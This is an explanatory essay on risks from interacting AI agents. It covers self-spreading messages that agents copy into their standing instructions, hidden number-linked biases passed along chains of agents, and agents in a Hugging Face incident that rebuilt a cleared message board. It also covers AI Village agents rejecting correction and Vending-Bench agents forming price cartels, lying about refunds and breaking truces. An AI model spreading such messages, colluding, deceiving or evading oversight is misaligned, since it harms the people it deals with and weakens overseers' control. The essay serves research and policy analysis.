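A language model chooses its next words based on the text it is given, which for an agent includes messages from other agents. A message can supply false information, a new technique, or a reason to do something the agent would otherwise refuse. It does not change the model itself, so its effect normally ends when the agent starts a new session without the earlier text. But many agents keep notes in files and read them at the start of the next session, and some can edit the file that holds their standing instructions. If another agent persuades them to copy a message into that file, the message will influence every later session, and it may include an instruction to send it to other agents.

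Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested how far such messages spread. They had a language model write the messages and repeatedly rework the most successful ones. In one set-up, an agent instructed to spread a belief joined five others on a coding project. A call to take the welfare of AI systems seriously spread among agents on almost every model tested. A call for AI to dominate people spread among agents on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those on GPT-5.4 or two Claude models. Gemini agents that adopted this belief seldom did anything seriously harmful, though they often discussed isolating or "purging" agents that had not.

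In the other set-up, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost everything except their files. Some messages asked for an action, such as advertising a cryptocurrency or running an unknown installation program. If an agent carrying a message meets n others and passes it to each with probability p, it creates about n × p new carriers, so the message spreads when n is greater than 1/p. Carriers that had copied the message into their standing instructions passed it on 55 per cent of the time, so meeting two agents would be enough for the message to spread. Those that had saved it in an ordinary file passed it on 17 per cent of the time and would have to meet about six.

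A short warning in the standing instructions about ideas that spread themselves made agents almost immune, even to messages reworked to overcome the warning. Some warned agents persuaded agents carrying the message to delete it. Agents with a task to do were also less likely to spread the message, often because they forgot about it. On a replica of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, messages that relied on text alone failed to spread. On the real Moltbook, the team found several attempts to spread such messages, but none was very successful. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

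The same message could work on models from different developers. The team developed most of its action messages on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and these messages usually worked on Google's Gemini 3 Flash too. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also from Anthropic, was immune. Its agents removed the message from their own instructions and warned the agents they met. Susceptibility depended more on the individual model than on the developer. However, the runs appear to have used copies of one model at a time, so they do not show how well a Claude agent would persuade a Gemini agent.

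A mixture of models might slow the spread. If half the agents that a carrier meets run on an immune model, its chance of passing on the message at each meeting falls from 55 per cent to about 27 per cent, so it has to meet about four agents instead of two to pass the message on once, on average. Papadopoulos and colleagues also expect a belief to be less likely to stay intact in a more varied population, because agents reword what they pass on.

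People can at least read these messages and object to them. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied an influence that a reader would not notice. It relies on accidental links that some models have between a number and an unrelated idea. For example, one model told to love the number 613 became more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The experimenters gave such instructions to the first agent in a chain of six, in which each agent talked to the next. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

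With the most effective number, the first agent named the lion 66 times as often as it did after conversations about random numbers. The sixth agent still named it about six times as often. But the lion was one of the stronger cases, and for seven of the ten animals tested, the effect on the sixth agent was too weak to distinguish from chance.

The effect on honesty was much smaller. In a chain of three agents, the experimenters compared numbers that made the first agent more truthful with numbers that made it less truthful. Switching between them changed the third agent's average score on a quiz about common misconceptions by only 0.4 percentage points. The original subtitle of *Thought Virus* included the phrase "viral misalignment", but its listing for the 2026 ICML conference has "spreading subliminal biases", which describes the results better.

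This hidden influence would probably weaken between different developers' agents, because Weckbecker and colleagues say that the links between numbers and ideas are specific to each model. They did not test whether it weakens, since they ran Qwen and Llama agents separately. An agent on a different model might still pick up the liking for 613 without the liking for lions. It could then pass the number to a third agent whose model links 613 to lions, and a test of the middle agent would find nothing wrong.

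Agents can also mislead each other with plain falsehoods. Anthropic had an agent make decisions, such as which route to take, from the reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar by comparing them, but nobody told it to expect lies. When Anthropic raised that rate, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent. The scouts were scripted programs, so the test does not show how Claude would cope with a liar that changes its story when challenged.

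Making agents more suspicious of each other would presumably make them worse at pooling information. In a companion test, all four members of a group knew the same facts, which favoured the wrong option, and each member also had private facts that favoured the right one when combined across the group. Groups on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups on other models only 17 to 36 per cent, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, however, which suggests that a model can become better at spotting lies without ignoring honest agents.

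### Whether misbehaving groups become more ambitious

Anderson argues that groups of misbehaving agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. His argument, which loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen, has three steps.

An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power and wider access than one with a modest goal, so it is less likely to succeed alone and has more reason to recruit others. OpenAI's agents seem to have looked for others mainly after getting stuck on their tasks, which fits this account of how groups form. But an agent can also get stuck on a modest goal if the task is hard enough, as these agents did. Anderson replies that more capable agents will get stuck less often on modest goals, so those that still need help will be the ones with ambitious goals.

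The next step in the argument is that if agents occasionally acquire new goals, ambitious goals should spread further through the group, because they give agents more reason to seek influence. Anderson calls this step more speculative and acknowledges that the Hugging Face incident does not support it, since the agents stayed focused on their test.

A study of chains of paired agents by Papadopoulos and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this step too. Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than harmless ones, even when the first agent was told to spread both. Many messages also became milder as agents reworded them. One message started by proclaiming the superiority of AI and ended as a suggestion to write some monitoring scripts, though agents kept passing it on just as often. The instruction to copy the message survived better than its content. However, these agents had only short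 conversations, and Anderson's claim is mainly about more capable agents that act for longer.

The last step is selection. When a developer shuts down groups of misbehaving agents, the groups that remain will be the hardest to detect or remove. OpenAI once cleared the agents' message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again. Accounts of the incident may also enter the training data of future models and make them more likely to behave the same way, although Anderson does not expect a single case to have a large effect. The weak point is his inference that more persistent groups will also be more ambitious, since a computer worm can be very hard to eradicate even if it only copies itself.

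Anderson calls the evidence from the incident mixed. It supports his account of how groups form and persist but includes no group whose goals became more ambitious. He expects all three effects to become stronger as models improve, and later incidents could test this prediction.

### Evidence from agents of different developers

The longest-running mixed group described so far is the AI Village, a project in which 27 agents share a group chat, email and documents for eight hours a day. The agents run on models from several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Kozobarich followed the project as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Her account shows what can happen but not how often, because the project is not a controlled experiment.

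False beliefs passed easily between these agents. In one game, the organisers had some agents secretly act as saboteurs. An agent running DeepSeek's model wrongly decided that the uneven spacing in code written by OpenAI's GPT-5 was a hidden message, and the group voted GPT-5 out. Another agent accidentally admitted in the group chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. A fellow agent produced the chat record, but others came to doubt it.

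The agents also resisted correction by people. They spent a day looking for a document that did not exist, and when the organisers told them so, they took it as an attempt to deceive them. In another project, a charity turned down a tool that the agents had built. By the end, the agents were telling other organisations that the charity was using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. False reports like that could do real damage in a market, but these arose because the agents had poor memory and trusted claims too much when others agreed with them. They do not show agents of different developers knowingly working together against their principals.

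In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues also used models from two developers. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to make six agents misbehave. Four agents ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. One researcher persuaded a Kimi agent called Ash to follow a "constitution" that the researcher could later edit. Ash then tried to talk another Kimi agent into shutting down and, without being asked, shared the document with a third. The Kimi and Claude agents were on separate servers, and humans prompted most of what the agents did.

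| Evidence | Agents that affected one another | Different developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible orders | Three copies of one Claude model | No |
| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents | No |
| UK AISI's tests | Mythos 5 and unspecified other agents | Not shown |
| Self-spreading messages | Apparently copies of one model in each run | No |
| Hidden biases | Copies of one Qwen or Llama model | No |
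| *Agents of Chaos* | Kimi agents with each other, Claude agents with each other | Not in the cases above |
| AI Village | Agents on several developers' models | Yes, but with mistakes rather than knowing disloyalty |

The pessimists' best evidence therefore comes almost entirely from agents of a single developer. It is hard to say whether mixing developers would increase or reduce the risk. Copies of one model may trust and follow each other more readily. Agents built on different models may be harder to recruit, but they may also misread each other more often, and no single company could switch them all off. Most of the experiments would be easy to repeat with agents from different developers.

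### Single-agent failures in large numbers

A sceptic may object that these are familiar alignment failures that happen to involve many agents. The counterfactual test supports this objection in the Hugging Face case, as it did for the wholesale market break-in. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 result also supports it. Each agent refused to pass the messages on, so nobody had to redesign the network to stop them from spreading.

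Researchers can also test the objection by measuring how often isolated agents attack under the same conditions. About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part, or 58 per cent. If contact between them made no difference, isolated agents should also attack about 58 per cent of the time. If isolated agents attacked only 1 per cent of the time, about 12 of the 1,200 would have attacked without contact, and contact would account for nearly all of the participation.

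The access METR asks for would let investigators make this comparison. Until then, the evidence is mixed. Some agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue and used methods their peers had supplied, which suggests that contact mattered. But if most of the agents that found the board were already trying to cheat, many might have misbehaved alone.

Even if contact between agents proves decisive, the remedy might still be better training of individual models. Anderson allows that contact may have made each agent worse, or that the group may have acted as a single agent that was less aligned than its members. In the first case, a developer could train each agent to resist bad influences, but the training has to avoid making agents stubborn. Many of the fights over the shared codebase ended because agents were willing to give way, although their willingness to go along with others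 probably helped the attack on Hugging Face grow.

An agent that stopped and asked its principal would have behaved well in both situations. Stopping to ask is ordinary good behaviour for a single agent, and a developer can train for it without knowing what other companies are building. But to test whether the training worked, the developer has to put the agent among others that pressure, mislead or obstruct it, including some built by other developers.

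## Whether competition favours less constrained agents

An agent that stops to ask its principal loses time, so a rival's agent that doesn't stop may buy the last pallet of tomatoes first. If this happens often, retailers will switch to agents that don't ask, and developers of cautious agents will lose customers. The agents in use will then become less restrained on average, even if no single agent changes. Biologists and economists call this selection. It could undermine the remedy of training each agent well, because the well-trained agents may lose business.

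### The fishing fleet

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats heading out to sea. A radio message tells them to turn back because whales have been sighted. Ninety boats do, some because their captains don't want to hurt the whales and others because their captains fear a fine. The other ten carry on and return with the day's only catch. Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time. Some captains might change their minds, but the share of boats that turn back could fall even if none did, because the ten successful owners can afford more boats.

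Bariach and Law expect AI agents to face this choice without an authority, fines or reputations to restrain them. They accept that well-aligned agents make the whole environment safer. But they want as much investment in the conditions under which agents interact as in aligning individual agents, partly because some agents will always be badly aligned.

In a hypothetical example of this drift, 10 per cent of agents are unrestrained and earn 1.2 per round, restrained agents earn 1.0, and each type multiplies in proportion to its earnings. The ratio of unrestrained to restrained agents starts at 1 to 9 and rises by a fifth each round, so unrestrained agents become the majority in round 13.

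Now suppose unrestrained agents risk a fine. Their average earnings per round fall by the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught in a round.

| After round | Unrestrained share, no penalty | Expected penalty of 0.1 | Expected penalty of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 22% | 15% | 6% |
| 13 | 54% | 28% | 3% |
| 30 | 96% | 66% | 0.5% |

The drift towards unrestrained agents reverses once the expected penalty exceeds 0.2, which is their entire advantage over restrained agents. A smaller penalty only slows the drift. If the fine equals one round's earnings for a restrained agent, the chance of being caught must exceed 20 per cent to reverse it. If that chance is only 2 per cent, the fine must exceed ten rounds' earnings.

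Catching an agent requires both detecting the misconduct and tracing it to someone who can pay. If the platform detects half of all faked delivery confirmations but can trace only a fifth of those, the chance of catching an agent is 10 per cent and the fine must exceed 2.

Timing also matters if the authority can handle only a few cases. Suppose there are 100 agents, and the authority can catch two unrestrained ones per round and fine each 1.5. When ten agents are unrestrained, each faces a 20 per cent chance of a fine, so the expected penalty is 0.3 and the unrestrained share falls. When 20 are unrestrained, the chance is 10 per cent, so the expected penalty is 0.15 and the unrestrained share grows. The authority can therefore stop the spread if it starts when ten agents are unrestrained, but not if it waits until there are 20.

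The example also assumes that the advantage stays the same as unrestrained agents multiply. In the fishing story it probably wouldn't, because the ten boats did well partly by having the fishing grounds to themselves. If the advantage vanished once half the agents were unrestrained, their share would stop growing at half.

### Whether anyone could impose the penalty

Some digital markets do have an authority that can punish misconduct. The platform in the tinned-food market, for example, can suspend a supplier whose agent fakes confirmations. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. If so, selection would favour restraint within each platform but could still favour misconduct in dealings between platforms.

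Poor records would weaken penalties everywhere. Mint's *Agentic AI can run amok* argues that courts need records of who deployed which agent before they can assign liability. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* is more pessimistic. It argues that liability rules rely on identifying an actor, an action and a harm, while agents may cause harm through thousands of small interactions. This objection is strong for a mass cancellation, where no single order does the damage, but weaker for a faked confirmation, which one agent sends and one deployer profits from.

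A fine also needs someone to pay it. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* predicts that some agents will eventually have no owner, pay for their own computing power and move between the companies that supply it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not reached this stage, since they kept running on OpenAI's computers. An ownerless agent would still need suppliers and customers, so a platform could punish it by shutting it out, but this would deter the agent only if it couldn't return under a new name.

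### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch extends the selection argument to human extinction in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until this "production web" can run without outside help. People receive cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies harm anyone. The companies eventually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

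Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or decline. Each version ends the same way, because competitive pressure favours faster production no matter who takes each step. Critch compares this to a group that keeps walking to a restaurant after one member wanders off. Correcting one company's agents might therefore change little. He recommends giving agents strong preferences against marginalising people and also reducing the competitive pressure.

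The story holds only if automation gives companies a lasting advantage, production continues without people, governments fall behind, and the companies' owners fail to agree on a limit.

Critics have questioned whether the argument from competition works if the agents are aligned with their owners. An aligned company would also automate and trade at full speed, but it would use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. If drinking water ran short, its agents would work to secure it. Although competition explains why companies produce so much, it doesn't explain why nobody spends the proceeds on people.

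Critch argues that owners would give up control gradually. For example, a board meets regularly with its automated chief executive until the meetings make the company slower than its rivals. The board then tells the executive to act without meetings. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the meetings, but no board can arrange this. Each company then serves its owners' wider interests less well, even though its executive obeys instructions.

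The time available to prevent this depends on how much the meetings slow a company's growth. Suppose dropping them lets one company in ten grow 1 per cent faster per quarter. Such companies would take 55 years to reach half the market, which gives governments a long time to make the meetings compulsory. With a 20 per cent advantage, they would take just over three years. Critch expects the early advantage of ignoring human values to be large, while his critics expect the disadvantage of preserving them to be small, but neither side has measured it.

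Critch wants more research on bargaining, fairness and transparency among agents, but he doesn't call this alignment research. His story therefore supports the idea of a distinct alignment problem less than its ending suggests.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also describes a catastrophe that needs no coordinated bid for power by AI systems. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human work. In the United States, pay for labour equals about 60 per cent of national output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. If AI systems replace workers, people lose their wages and therefore their influence over what companies make. A government that relies on taxing AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens.

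Competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI agents, because a company that keeps strict human oversight may fall behind one that lets agents choose investments and suppliers. Employers must also follow wage and safety rules for human workers that do not apply to software. As people come to expect automation, they invest less in training, which makes human workers even less competitive. Companies can then use their growing wealth to influence laws that might have slowed automation.

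Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might stay rich through shares or government payments but make fewer of the decisions, or they might be unable to afford land and energy because AI systems outbid them. They conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough. However, by "alignment" they mean how well any system, including an economy, satisfies what people want, which is a looser standard than meeting a target fixed in advance.

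*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a related one by Kasirzadeh, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while agents still needed human supervisors, companies would keep paying people, and the argument would lose its main premise.

A second reply is that someone must own the automated companies. If the agents serve those owners faithfully, the result could be extreme inequality among people rather than humanity's loss of control, and extreme inequality is an old political problem. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owners could keep control, because AI systems would work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to oversee. Owners might keep control if their agents gave them honest summaries, but that depends on single-agent alignment.

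Much of this reasoning would apply to any competitive economy:

| Premise | Does it depend on AI agents? |
|---|---|
| Profitable companies grow and others copy them | No. |
| Restraint costs the company that practises it | No, but waiting for human approval costs more as agents get faster. |
| Rich companies weaken the rules that restrain them | No. |
| Successful conduct can spread exactly and almost at once | Mostly. Companies copy each other's methods imperfectly, whereas a developer can update every copy of a model. |
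| Production can continue without human workers | Yes. Earlier machines replaced particular tasks and left people with others. |

A developer's ability to update every copy of its model could slow the drift as well as speed it up. Each captain in the fishing fleet decides separately, but a developer's training decision applies to every agent that runs on its model. The developer could restrain thousands of agents in a single release if it knows which training produces restraint and is willing to bear the cost.

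### Cartels and refunds in a vending-machine business

The best-documented attempt to do this involves Vending-Bench, a test by the start-up Andon Labs. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. The agents know their competitors are AI agents but see only human names, not which models the competitors use, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

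Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 when it ran the business alone, and it formed a price cartel in the Arena, as Futurism reported. Opus 4.6 and two later Claude models also lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Anthropic blamed this behaviour on training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and then left that training out of Opus 4.8.

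Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 had improved less completely than Anderson had described. It no longer lied about refunds or used supplies as leverage. It still fixed prices, though less often, and frequently threatened price wars against agents that broke the agreement. In one case it considered whether another agent might report it, decided that the rules did not forbid coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent.

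Opus 4.8 also made much less money. It sent about 30 times as much cash to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted prices roughly twice as high. In the Arena it lost to both Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Greater restraint, such as honesty, could explain only part of these poor results, because Opus 4.8 also left its machine half empty and overpriced its drinks. It did better with less reasoning effort, which Andon Labs thinks helped it remember events for longer.

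The weakness against fraud probably matters more to a developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model was more honest than Opus 4.7 but somewhat easier to manipulate with instructions hidden in the text it reads. Anthropic says its other safeguards closed this gap in practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks the missing training probably caused the weakness. If so, Anthropic could not change how its agents treated others without also changing how well they defended themselves. In a market with other developers' agents, weaker defences could cost its customers money.

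Anthropic released Opus 4.8 anyway, which is modest evidence against the view that competition forces developers to choose the more ruthless agent. But Anthropic gave up little by doing so, because Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 on nearly all of the company's other capability tests, and few customers choose a model for how well it runs vending machines.

The improvement did not last through later releases. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to induce it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided the conduct that was easiest to detect rather than the most harmful, and cautions against reading too much into one test. Opus 4.8 had also seemed to decline misconduct because it feared consequences, whereas an older Claude model had given ethical reasons. A penalty would have to be credible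 to deter agents of this kind.

According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, invented competitors' quotes to bargain with suppliers and broke 11 truces, while OpenAI's model broke two and Moonshot AI's Kimi broke one. Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in six Arena runs. Yet TechFeed reports that Anthropic had described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. A low average rate of deception in a developer's own tests may therefore be a poor predictor of how an agent behaves under commercial pressure.

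These agents often recognised that they were in a simulation and that no real customer would suffer. They were also instructed to do whatever it took to maximise their balance, which few companies would put in writing. The test shows how agents can behave under such an instruction, but it is poor evidence of how they behave in ordinary businesses.

### What customers and insurers would punish

Competition can favour restrained agents if misconduct drives business away. Suppose a supplier's agent saves £20 by refusing a refund, and the retailer buys elsewhere from then on. At a profit of 5p a tin, the supplier is worse off once it has lost more than 400 sales. Critch himself cites work showing that competition has sometimes raised safety standards in other industries.

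The Arena results do not show that the most ruthless agent wins. In one July round, Opus 5 finished with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400, although Opus 5 broke far more truces across the whole test. Kimi K3, which broke the fewest, finished with about $3,200. Because the three models also differ in skill, these results can't isolate the effect of restraint. A better test would run the same model with and without an instruction to deal honestly.

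Insurers could make the penalty more predictable. If an unrestrained agent causes claims averaging 0.3 per round, charging the deployer a premium of that amount turns the 0.2 advantage into a loss. An insurer can also refuse cover until the deployer limits the agent's permissions. But it will charge only for claims that the deployer might have to pay, so it needs the same records as a court.

The market pressure described here mainly protects people who can take their business elsewhere. A retailer will drop a purchasing agent that wastes its money, but may be pleased with one that deceives suppliers on its behalf. Customers of a cartel have no cheaper seller to turn to. Competition could therefore favour agents that serve their principals at everyone else's expense. Such agents would pass a test of individual alignment, and the harm they caused would be an ordinary externality.

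The pressure towards restraint may also be weaker on consumers' agents, because no compliance department vets them. Restraint could then become more common among companies' agents and less common among the consumers' agents they deal with.

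## Whether existing regulation, standards and gradual adoption are enough

Fines, insurance premiums and lost customers encourage restraint only if someone can detect misconduct and respond to it. Optimists expect existing institutions to become able to detect and respond to misconduct by AI agents, as they did with earlier technologies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say little about agents of different developers, so anyone applying their argument to such agents has to extend it.

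### The optimists' premises

The argument starts from the idea that unsafe technology is usually an externality. Narayanan and Kapoor point to steamboats, meatpacking and early aviation, where competing companies neglected safety because other people bore much of the cost. Customers found it hard to judge the risks, so they had little reason to go elsewhere. Rules can shift the cost back to the companies, and once companies bear it, they stop competing by neglecting safety. Inspections and standards control how a company works, liability makes it pay for the damage it causes, and labels give customers information they could not get for themselves.

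Interaction makes the right charge harder to calculate. Suppose 40 retailers' agents each cancel ten orders in one morning. Suppliers can absorb 200 cancellations, and each one after that costs them £100, so the 400 cancellations cost them £20,000. If any one retailer had kept its ten orders, the suppliers would still have lost £19,000, so each retailer could argue in court that its own cancellations made little difference. A platform could deal with this by charging £100 for each cancellation once the day's total passes 200. The fee works whichever models the agents run on, as long as their instructions include keeping costs down. But only the platform can set it, because no one else sees the total.

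Defences can also work without any change to the model. A request to a model for a persuasive email looks the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because the attacker keeps the rest of the plan in separate software. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to protect the places an attacker would target, through measures such as email filters and limits on what each program can access. They expect the same defences to help against misaligned AI. In the wholesale market, such defences would include payment limits and locked bookings.

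Pessimists similarly argue that tests of single models miss what agents do together. Both sides therefore accept that a developer cannot establish safety by examining only its own model, but they disagree about whether defences outside the model are enough.

The optimists' argument also depends on adoption being slow enough for people to learn from small failures. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to try an AI system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that took instructions too literally would fail early.

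This reasoning is weaker for interactions between agents than for single agents. A retailer's purchasing agent may perform well for a year while most sellers are human, then fail once the sellers use agents too. The retailer would have had no reason to repeat its tests, because its own agent had not changed.

### Self-driving cars and social media

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that safety and commercial success have gone together in the self-driving car industry. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these results, but they leave open how much Tesla's aggressive approach will hurt the company, and four companies are a small sample.

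Social media turned out differently. The algorithms that choose what users see are also a kind of AI, and TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely on them more. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that market pressure was arguably too weak to protect the public and that regulators acted slowly. They explain the contrast partly by the fact that people can usually trace a crash to a product failure, while researchers still dispute what harm social media causes. Transport has also had more than a century to develop safety standards, and in the early decades few people held carmakers responsible for safety.

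They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. Harms from interacting agents include both kinds:

| Harm | Who notices it? | Can anyone trace it to a responsible company? | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked delivery confirmation | The retailer, when no tins arrive | Yes, from the shipper's records | Cars |
| Attack on another company's computers | The victim | Usually, if developers open their records | Cars |
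| Mass cancellation | Everyone | Only to many companies that each did a little | Between the two |
| Matched prices | Perhaps nobody, because buyers never see the competitive price | With difficulty, since no seller need have broken a rule | Social media |
| Misbehaviour that spreads between agents | Nobody at first | With difficulty, if it has passed through several developers' agents | Social media |

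A harm can involve several companies' products and still be easy to attribute. Car crashes often involve vehicles from two manufacturers, but each crash happens at one place and time, leaves physical evidence, and is covered by traffic rules that set out who should have given way. When prices set by AI agents drift upwards over a month, investigators have no single event to examine and may have no rule to apply.

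Investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face partly because one company, OpenAI, had built all the agents and held their records. If the agents had come from three developers, investigators would have needed records from all three, and each could have blamed the others. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend mandatory incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers. These measures would make such harms easier to trace, as would rules on which records companies must keep.

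### What financial supervisors ask of firms

Finance is a good test of the optimists' view because its supervisors have long dealt with failures that spread. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial authorities, consulted on AI in June 2026. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) proposed 12 practices. Four concern how a firm's board and managers govern AI, six concern the management of each use, and two concern cyber security and outside suppliers. None is binding, and the FSB calls them a "menu", but it strongly encourages boards to consult them.

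In the draft, the FSB asked firms to limit what agents may do and to require human approval for risky actions such as large payments, according to CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. In its stronger final version, published on 15 October, the FSB called on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, as CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents do not reason like people. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that agents' capabilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. A firm's first assessment of an agent may soon be out of date as a result.

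Approval triggers are a sensible compromise because they save people's attention for the actions that need it most. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a person has to approve every action, either the approval becomes a formality or a less safe competitor wins the business. But a trigger that depends on one agent's actions can miss a danger that comes from many agents. For example, if 200 firms each require approval for sales above £1 million, and their agents all sell £900,000 of the same bond within a minute, the market has to absorb £180 million of sales that nobody reviewed, although every firm followed its own rule.

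The FSB recognises this kind of risk, warning in its draft that firms with the same models or data may act alike and make a crisis worse, and that several agents "may interact in unanticipated ways". But it addresses the practices to individual institutions. The fullest summary of the final version, InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), also describes them as controls that each institution applies to its own AI. The FSB did not develop the draft practices to deal with the most advanced models, as the law firm Orrick (2026) points out, although some of the practices would help.

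Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects to this focus on single firms. Its *Response to Consultation* argues that nobody inside one firm can see herding or the combined effect of many firms' agents. A firm also has little reason to manage a risk that would mainly harm others. Better Markets wants supervisors to monitor how far the whole sector depends on the same models and strategies, and to run exercises involving many firms at once.

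Better Markets gives the example of a crash in cryptocurrency prices in October 2025. By its account, trading programs sold at the same time and set off about $19.3 billion of forced sales within an hour. The crash illustrates how quickly automated selling can spread, but Better Markets offers no evidence that language-model agents took part. Its proposal to monitor the whole sector also fits the optimists' view quite well, since such monitoring is ordinary work for a financial supervisor. The dispute here is about whether supervisors are doing that work yet.

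In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors at the end of August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board and governor of the Bank of England, urged financial firms and technology suppliers to prepare for severe disruption that affects several firms at once (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). Bailey was writing about cyber attacks, but a bank that can keep working when a shared supplier fails is also better prepared for agents that all make the same mistake. American bank regulators have been slower. According to Better Markets, they left generative AI and agents out of their revised guidance on model risk in April 2026 because the technology was "novel and rapidly evolving".

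### How far the EU's AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it too attaches duties to particular products. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, a provider will have to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include the results of foreseeable interaction with other AI systems. The provider will therefore have to consider how other companies' agents might endanger its own system, but it will not have to show that all the systems are safe together, and it may be unable to. Pricing agents for tinned food probably fall outside these duties anyway, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers matters such as hiring and credit scoring.

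Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to assess and reduce the systemic risks of those models. A careful provider could examine how its model behaves alongside a rival's, but it would still be assessing only its own product. The Act therefore covers interaction as one source of risk from a provider's model, but it makes no one responsible for the joint behaviour of several providers' models.

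The Act could still help authorities notice such behaviour. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, whose staff might recognise that three companies had described different parts of the same event. They could do so only after the harm had occurred, and only if each company knew its model had been involved.

Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* notes that the FSB's practices match ideas in the AI Act and in the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, including board oversight, documentation and supplier management. This overlap makes compliance simpler, but a bank that meets both sets of requirements may still know nothing about how its agents affect those of other banks.

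### What agent protocols leave open

Technical standards could supply some of the missing rules, because agents need common formats to deal with one another reliably. Two prominent standards are Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced in 2024, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, introduced in 2025. MCP sets out how an agent finds and uses tools and data. Under A2A, an agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills, its address and the credentials it requires. Other agents can then send it a task and check whether the task is in progress, complete or failed.

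In the wholesale market, such protocols would let the purchasing agent find the shipper's booking agent and send it an order in a form it can process. Credentials would make it harder to impersonate the shipper, and permissions could stop one retailer's agent from changing another's booking. A clear message that a booking had failed might prevent some of the confusion that leads agents to undo each other's work.

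These protocols do not govern agents' goals or their conduct in a dispute. A credential can show that a delivery confirmation came from the shipper's agent, but not that the tins arrived. If two agents both have permission to book the last lorry, the message format does not determine which one should get it. Pricing agents could follow a protocol and still keep their prices high.

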